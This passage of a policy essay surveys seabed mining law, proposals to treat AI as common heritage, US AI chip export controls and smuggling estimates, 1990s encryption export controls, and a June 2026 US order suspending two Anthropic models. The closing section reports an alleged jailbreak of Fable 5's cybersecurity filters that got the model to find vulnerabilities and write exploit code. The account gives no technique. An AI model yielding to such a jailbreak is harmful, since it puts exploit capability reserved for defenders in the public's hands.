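The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994) requires developing countries that want mining technology to seek it on the open market, on fair commercial terms. If they can't get it there, the agreement calls on other governments to help, provided that the owners' intellectual property is protected. The General Assembly approved this revision of the Convention on the Law of the Sea by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

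Developing countries gave up much of what they had won in 1982, which was probably easier because neither side expected to earn money from seabed mining soon. By 1990, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century.

### The dispute over American permits

The United States has its own seabed mining law, which Congress passed in 1980 as a stopgap while the UN talks continued. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permits through an American subsidiary. It already had exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

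In January 2026 the US agency in charge, NOAA, began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company then raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, part of which overlaps with its subsidiaries' contracts, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Other firms followed. In the main nodule field, between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas that companies have requested or received from the United States come to about half of what the Authority has allotted in 25 years, according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

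NOAA has certified the company's exploration application, a step before granting a licence. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that the agency had withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on both its licence and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

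The legal question is whether a treaty's rule can bind a country that never joined the treaty. The US government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, which it may exercise as long as it shows reasonable regard for others. Reis de Carvalho (2025), who heads the Authority, argues in *Statement on the US Executive Order* that the ban on unilateral mining binds every state because it has become customary international law. Nearly every country has joined the convention, and the United States voted for a UN declaration of the common heritage principle in 1970. But the American law of 1980 shows that the United States never accepted the Authority's monopoly, and a country that objects to a customary rule consistently from the start can sometimes be exempt from it.

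van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, reports that a NOAA official stressed the importance of making environmental monitoring data public. Openness would help, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for damage. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that countries outside the convention still have a duty under customary law to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects in advance. Mining stirs up sediment, which drifts out of the licensed area whatever the licence says. This argument may be more useful than the one about ownership, because it doesn't require the United States to accept the Authority.

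Seabed mining is hard to hide because a ship has to work in one place for months, and the United States is acting openly. It is less clear how other countries will respond. Members of the convention have a duty not to recognise anyone's rights to minerals mined outside its rules, so they could refuse to let their companies buy or refine the metal. This would work like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, but only if the countries with refineries were willing to lose the business.

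The Authority's position is weak because it still has no rules for commercial mining. In 2021, Nauru tried to force the Authority to finish them by invoking a clause in the 1994 revision that set a two-year deadline, but the Authority missed it. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports another delay in July 2026. The annual assembly also ended without agreement, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), and more than 45 countries now want a moratorium.

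The Authority has also been investigating whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries broke their contracts. In July, according to the company itself (TMC, 2026), an international tribunal ordered the Authority to follow due process and tell the subsidiaries clearly what the inquiry was about. The orders are provisional and don't decide whether they did anything wrong.

### Restraint and profit

Restraint has held best where there was little to gain from breaking it. Nobody has mined Antarctica or put a nuclear bomb in orbit, while whaling, krill fishing and satellite launches have all strained the rules or escaped them. The seabed dispute, however, began before anyone had shown that mining would be profitable. The hope of profit and the American government's wish for its own supply of critical minerals were enough to start it.

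The high seas biodiversity agreement is a possible counterexample. It took effect on 17 January 2026 after nearly two decades of negotiation, during which the genetic material of sea creatures became more valuable to drug companies and others. It lets members create protected areas in international waters, requires assessments of environmental damage and shares the benefits from genetic material. The agreement has 104 members, according to allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*, and they will hold their first conference in January 2027.

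But the agreement hasn't yet made anyone give up much. It leaves mining to the Seabed Authority and most fishing to existing organisations, and its members haven't yet created a protected area. Dawn's *High Seas Treaty redrawing global ocean rules* notes that the United States has signed but not ratified it and that Russia hasn't signed. The treaty shows that governments can agree on procedures while a resource gains value, which is easier than agreeing to leave the resource alone.

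A treaty on fur seals is a much better counterexample. By 1911 hunters from several countries had killed most of the seals in the North Pacific by shooting them at sea, where many sank before anyone could collect them. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) banned hunting at sea and left the killing to the countries that owned the breeding islands. In return, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of the skins they took on land to Japan and another 15% to Canada. The main herd recovered to more than a million, and the treaty lasted until Japan left it in 1941.

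Sealing was profitable throughout, so countries can sometimes agree to limit a profitable activity. The sealing treaty worked because it had only four members and because restraint produced more skins, some of which could go to the countries that had given up hunting. The Montreal Protocol's fund similarly paid poorer countries to convert their factories. A halt to frontier AI would be harder to pay for. Its main benefit would be preventing a disaster, which wouldn't produce anything to share, so the payments would have to come from somewhere else.

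### The claim that AI is common heritage

The AI industry is one possible source of benefits to distribute. If countries without frontier developers received a share, they would have more reason to accept limits on who can build frontier models. This is the most practical argument for treating AI as common heritage, though many of the idea's supporters care more about fairness.

Few proposals to share AI internationally would give it the full legal status that the seabed has. China's government has called AI a public good for the world and wants more help for developing countries. UN advisers have proposed a global fund to give poorer countries computing power and training. Among scholars, Hausenloy and Dennis write of an AI commons, and Garrido-Merchán wants communities to govern AI resources together. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new international bodies,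 lists distributing benefits or access as one of seven models for such a body.

If the 1982 rules applied in full to frontier models, a developer would need a contract from an international authority before training one. It could run the model but not own it outright, and it would have to hand over part of its revenue and share its methods. Under the equivalent of the two-site rule, it would also have to give up a second model as good as the one it kept. A mining company that gives up a site loses the nodules in it, whereas a developer can copy a model for almost nothing and would lose only its advantage over competitors, which is most of what the company is worth.

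Governments would also have to give up authority over companies and data centres on their own territory. No government had to do this for the deep seabed, which lies outside every country's borders. Industrial countries rejected compulsory technology transfer in 1982 for an industry that did not yet exist, so the United States and China seem unlikely to accept it now for one of their most valuable industries.

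The main objection in principle is that companies build AI models, and pay for the engineers and chips, whereas seabed nodules formed naturally over millions of years and no one has a better claim to them than anyone else. A company that had to give its model away might not have built it. People who want frontier development to slow down may not mind this, but anyone who hopes to share the proceeds should, because there would be less to share.

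The best reply is that developers trained their models on books, pictures, computer code and conversations produced by a very large number of people, most of whom received no payment, and relied on decades of publicly funded research. This is a good argument that developers owe something to others, but it is less clear that they owe it to humankind in equal shares. A novelist whose books were in the training data has a stronger claim than someone who wrote nothing, and a lot of online text comes from rich countries. Training a model on a book also doesn't use up the book, whereas mining removes a nodule from the seabed.

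UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, faced a similar problem with human genes. In a 1997 declaration, it called the human genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and said that the genome "in its natural state" should not give rise to financial gains. This left companies free to profit from tests and medicines they developed from it. By the same reasoning, the raw record of human culture might be common heritage while a model trained on it would not be.

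A duty to share benefits doesn't have to depend on who owns the model, since governments tax many things they don't own. The high seas agreement has a simple method for sharing the benefits of genetic material, including gene sequences stored as computer files. Until its members agree on another method, each developed country will pay half as much as its dues to the treaty's budget into a fund every year, so nobody has to work out how much each company earned from each microbe. Countries with large AI industries could pay into a fund in the same way, without an international authority examining any developer's accounts.

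What the fund provides matters more for containment than how it raises the money. If poorer countries receive model weights, more people can misuse the models, and nobody can take the copies back. Paid access to a model on its developer's servers carries less of this risk and still gives doctors, teachers and businesses most of the benefit. But the developer's government could cut off access in a dispute, so countries that depended on it would have good reason to keep asking for the weights.

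## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

The treaties on weapons, CFCs and places without owners all required governments to accept limits on themselves. Since October 2022 the United States has instead used its own law to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. China never agreed to these controls and has no duty to help enforce them, and reselling a controlled chip isn't illegal there. Supporters hope the controls will preserve an American lead, slow China down or keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. All three goals depend on the fact that few companies can make such chips.

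### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and a few others, such as AMD and Google, design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, including Nvidia's H200, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has not let ASML sell any to China.

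Chinese factories can print fairly fine circuits with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of it.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the US government can bar a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one.

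ASML's lithography machines are a better chokepoint than uranium ore was in 1946, because prospectors can find new ore, while a rival to ASML would take many years to build. Finished chips are harder to track, because a server containing eight of them looks much like any other server and its owner can resell it.

### The rules up to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) adds that the controls limited what Americans could do for Chinese chipmakers anywhere in the world, even when no American product was involved.

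At first, a chip needed an export licence only if it was very fast and had a very fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection on its chips and sold them to China legally. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries.

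Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated more slowly but ran trained models well because it had fast memory. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the purpose was to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious, because it was meant to manage the spread of computing power worldwide. It put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries could buy limited numbers, and China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes were shut out. The rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that this applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.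 Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the rule would keep the best technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether a worldwide system of quotas would have worked.

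### Permission to sell, and China's refusal to buy

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China, then reversed itself in July. In August Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China*, 2025). In December he allowed sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee.

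BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal in January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200, but it would now consider each application individually. An American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the seller has to show that American customers won't wait longer. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to American users, so China could get up to a third of the two countries' combined supply of these older chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

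The Chinese government then blocked most of the H200s to push its technology companies towards domestic chips. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200s.

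### The rules in force in December 2026

A new BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and for the first time dealt directly with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe its main provisions. Together, the new rule and the earlier ones produce the following system.

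| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Blackwell or newer chips to China | Licence required, normally refused |
| H200s and weaker controlled chips to China | BIS considers each application, with the January conditions |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad | Licence required, normally refused |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required unless the recipient is US-owned and the supplier reports monthly |
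| Advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | Licence required unless only preapproved companies take part |
| Advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | BIS considers each application |

A "large amount" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. Services that only recommend products or content are exempt.

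The legal basis for this rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law clearly supports the whole rule, and a court might narrow it.

### How much computing power China has

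Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* also compares the largest sites and finds that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

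Export controls explain only part of this gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. But smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium Chinese customers would have no reason to pay if they could get enough chips legally.

Chinese executives have also said the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both had an interest in looser controls, but so does Nvidia, which says the opposite about their effect.

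Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the first and largest stage of training, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026).

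Large, capable models can be trained without Nvidia's chips. In 2025, Huawei trained a language model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own chips and reported results similar to those of DeepSeek's R1. Zhipu (Z.ai) trained an image generator entirely on domestic chips, and Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on chips of its own design. However, Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform, found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Huawei's chips. The strongest Chinese open-weight models appear to depend on Nvidia.

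### Estimating what smugglers bring in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggling both from the chips that leave legal supply chains and from the chips that reach buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, since every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

For the first estimate, the researchers added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which together had the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Half of that total came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to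 sell.

The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. Combining them gave 660,000, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 250,000 if they detect 80% of smuggling and 2 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI considered both rates plausible.

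CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. This agreement is limited support for either figure, because Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about the grey market. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

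C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found a much smaller but better documented flow in procurement records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. That is too few chips to train a frontier model, but the purchases show that the controls don't reliably keep chips from the users Washington worries about most.

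### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually avoid smuggling chips by renting them in another country. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly arranged to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia.

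Researchers at Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit group, found traces of such chips inside published models. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, and their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132, while its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version. Some of these starting numbers barely change during training. The researchers selected 469 rows of numbers from a DeepSeek model and reproduced 461 of them on a Blackwell chip, but could not do so on an H100, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026). The method also gave the correct result for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) reports.

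The starting numbers in six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, while those in recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and others still matched Hopper. A match shows which kind of chip created the starting numbers, but only suggests that the same kind did the training, and it doesn't show where the chips were. An American official believes DeepSeek's were in Inner Mongolia, which would mean they had been smuggled, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

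Renting seems to have become a very large business. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. If that is right, the rule will hurt the countries that host the data centres more than it hurts Nvidia, and their governments will have less reason to help enforce it. Malaysia has nevertheless said it will require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

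### What Nvidia knew, and what a chip could report

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He said the smuggling happened several sales down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying in past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip.

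Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Whether Megaspeed smuggled chips also affects the smuggling estimates, because the company accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

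Investigators usually trace chips through shipping and payment records, months or years later. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the controls govern sales but don't verify where chips end up, and proposes authorising chips cryptographically over mobile networks.

A simpler location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the round trip takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

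$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Singapore is roughly 2,000 km from the nearest part of China, so a reply that reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds comes from no more than 1,500 km away and can't have come from China. Slow networks can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. A smuggler would have to extract the key or disconnect the chip, and a chip that stopped answering would itself be a reason to investigate.

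Location checks could expose diversion in days instead of years, though they wouldn't reveal who was renting a chip. Older chips might also lack a key secure enough for these checks. Nvidia has promised tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a much stronger form of control, chips whose AI performance could be reduced. But foreign customers would have good reason to avoid a chip that another government might slow down.

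### Keeping a lead

The controls have probably helped preserve an American lead in computing power. Two years of smuggling did not bring China close to the American total, and Chinese developers still seek out Nvidia's chips. But a lead in computing power does not guarantee better models, since a follower can copy published methods or use distillation.

The US government has also used "lead" in two conflicting senses. One is having more computing power than China, which is a reason to withhold chips. The other is having the world depend on American technology, which is a reason to sell them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, used the second sense to defend the H200 sales. The 50% cap is a compromise between the two goals, and would have allowed China a great deal of compute if the Chinese government had wanted it.

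### Slowing China down

If the cost of matching a capability falls fourfold a year, as in the earlier arithmetic, a Chinese developer that pays smugglers one and a half to two times the normal price loses roughly three and a half to six months. The shortage of chips probably matters more than their price. About seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China, and a developer that had to wait for costs to fall sevenfold would be about 17 months behind. This probably overstates the delay the controls cause, because some of the gap would exist without them and no developer uses a whole country's chips to train one model.

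Nvidia and AMD argue that the harm from the controls outweighs the benefit of any delay, because they speed up China's own chip industry by giving it guaranteed customers. Investors seem to agree that those customers are valuable. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, raised about $1.1 billion when it listed its shares in December 2025, and their price rose about 500%. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026.

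The Chinese government was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency in chips before 2022. When the United States allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. The 600,000 chips held in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. It is hard to argue that selling more chips would keep China dependent on Nvidia when its government is turning them away. Nvidia could reply that the earlier controls taught the Chinese government not to rely on American suppliers, but there is no good way to test this.

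The better reply to Nvidia's argument is that a chip industry needs more than customers. Controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but controls on lithography machines and memory limit how many it can make. Nvidia's argument would be very strong against a policy that restricted only finished chips, but it is weaker against the actual policy, which restricts all three, at least for now. If China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines and memory, the United States will permanently lose this way of limiting Chinese chip production, and the controls will have given Chinese companies a reason to develop those technologies sooner.

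### Keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals

The controls do much less against criminals and terrorists. They apply to countries and companies, so a criminal in the United States can buy or rent a chip. The November rule's threshold of about 750 H100s is also far more than anyone needs to run a single downloaded model.

Chip controls could still help by delaying the training of dangerous models that a Chinese developer would later publish. But as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes, the controls can't stop a developer from releasing weights it has already trained. DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both carry traces of chips that the United States never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and anyone can now download either model.

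## US export controls on software, from encryption to Claude Mythos 5

Customs officers can't stop a download the way they can stop a shipment of chips, but the US government has twice tried to regulate software exports roughly as it regulates weapons. Until 2000 it restricted strong encryption, which keeps messages secret, and for two and a half weeks in June 2026 it restricted two AI models from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Encryption spread abroad anyway, though it took years to reach ordinary products. Anthropic switched off the AI models on the day of the order, which it could do because customers used them over the internet and never had a copy.

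### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Armies and spies were long its main users, so the US government put it on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Anyone exporting an encryption program needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA had reason to fear that it would lose much of its intelligence if every foreign government and company could easily buy good encryption.

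By the 1990s software companies and their customers wanted encryption too. In 1992 the NSA and the industry agreed that mass-market programs could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and the NSA could presumably try them all with ease. Americans could buy the same programs with 128-bit keys, which were too long for anyone to break this way.

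Other people soon learned to break the short keys. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez took eight days to find the 40-bit key to a message from Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and some larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so a search at Goldberg's speed would have taken about 26 years. Yet in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a special machine that cost under $250,000.

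The government wanted exported software to use keys that only the NSA could break, but keys of the permitted length became easier to break until a student could do it. A fixed limit on training compute would become outdated in the same way.

Companies that wanted to offer Americans stronger encryption had to make two versions of their products. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys to people in the United States and Canada, and one with 40-bit keys to everyone else. Many Americans ended up with the weaker version because it was easier to get, since users had to confirm that they were entitled to the stronger one. As a compromise, Lotus used 64-bit keys in the export version of its Notes program but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read, so the NSA had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess 64. Swedish officials who used Notes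 were unhappy to learn about this in 1997.

### A program printed as a book

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and peace campaigner in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. He hurried the release because a bill in the Senate seemed likely to pressure companies to give the government access to private messages. PGP soon appeared on the internet, and people abroad had copies within days. Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

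The rules were awkward to apply because they covered code on a disk but not the same code on paper. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with many pages of encryption code, but not a floppy disk of the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to rebuild a newer version of PGP, apparently without anyone breaking American law. Protesters also wore encryption code on T-shirts, and Kapoor and Narayanan show one of the shirts in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

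### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. The NSA had designed it to encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key while still allowing police to decrypt them. Each chip had a permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant could collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the call's key and listen.

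The block also contained a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to confirm that the block was genuine. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, realised that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one, which took about 40 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but fast enough for email. The user could then send messages with the NSA's strong encryption, and the police could not use the fake block to decrypt them.

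Use of the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought it. Foreigners had especially little reason to buy a phone when US agencies held its keys. At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's export rules and tried a softer version of the same idea. It let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

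### The Bernstein case and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, largely because officials had so much discretion to refuse a licence and courts had so little power to review their decisions. The court later withdrew this ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

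The January 2000 rules let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers in almost every country after a single government review, and let programmers publish source code online if they told the government where to find it. The lawsuits were one of several reasons for the change. Online shopping depended on encryption, and software companies had allies in Congress and were losing customers to foreign competitors. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

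### What the encryption controls achieved

Criminals and foreign officials could still get strong encryption by downloading PGP. But the controls did bind large American companies, which made much of the world's software. For most of the 1990s, this kept strong encryption out of programs that foreigners used every day, and few people looked for something better. In 1996, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, although it recommended relaxing them. The delay was probably valuable to the NSA, but the intelligence the agency gained is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified the controls.

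Some of that harm came long after 2000. Many web servers still accepted the weak export keys because nobody had removed the old code. In 2015 and 2016, researchers published three attacks that exploited it, called FREAK, Logjam and DROWN. In a FREAK attack, someone who intercepted the traffic between a browser and a server could make them use an export key that cost about $100 in rented computing to break. The NSA's website was vulnerable to FREAK. DROWN threatened about a third of all servers that offered encrypted web pages.

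### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June and share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping defenders repair their software. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

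| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
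| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic received it at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Netscape had faced a milder version of this problem, because it is hard for a company selling software online to know who its customers are.

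Commerce's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos's abilities. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* identifies the partner as Amazon. The concern was understandable, because a reliable jailbreak would have given the public the model that Anthropic had reserved for defenders.

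Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak did this. It said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that the US government had no power to switch off.

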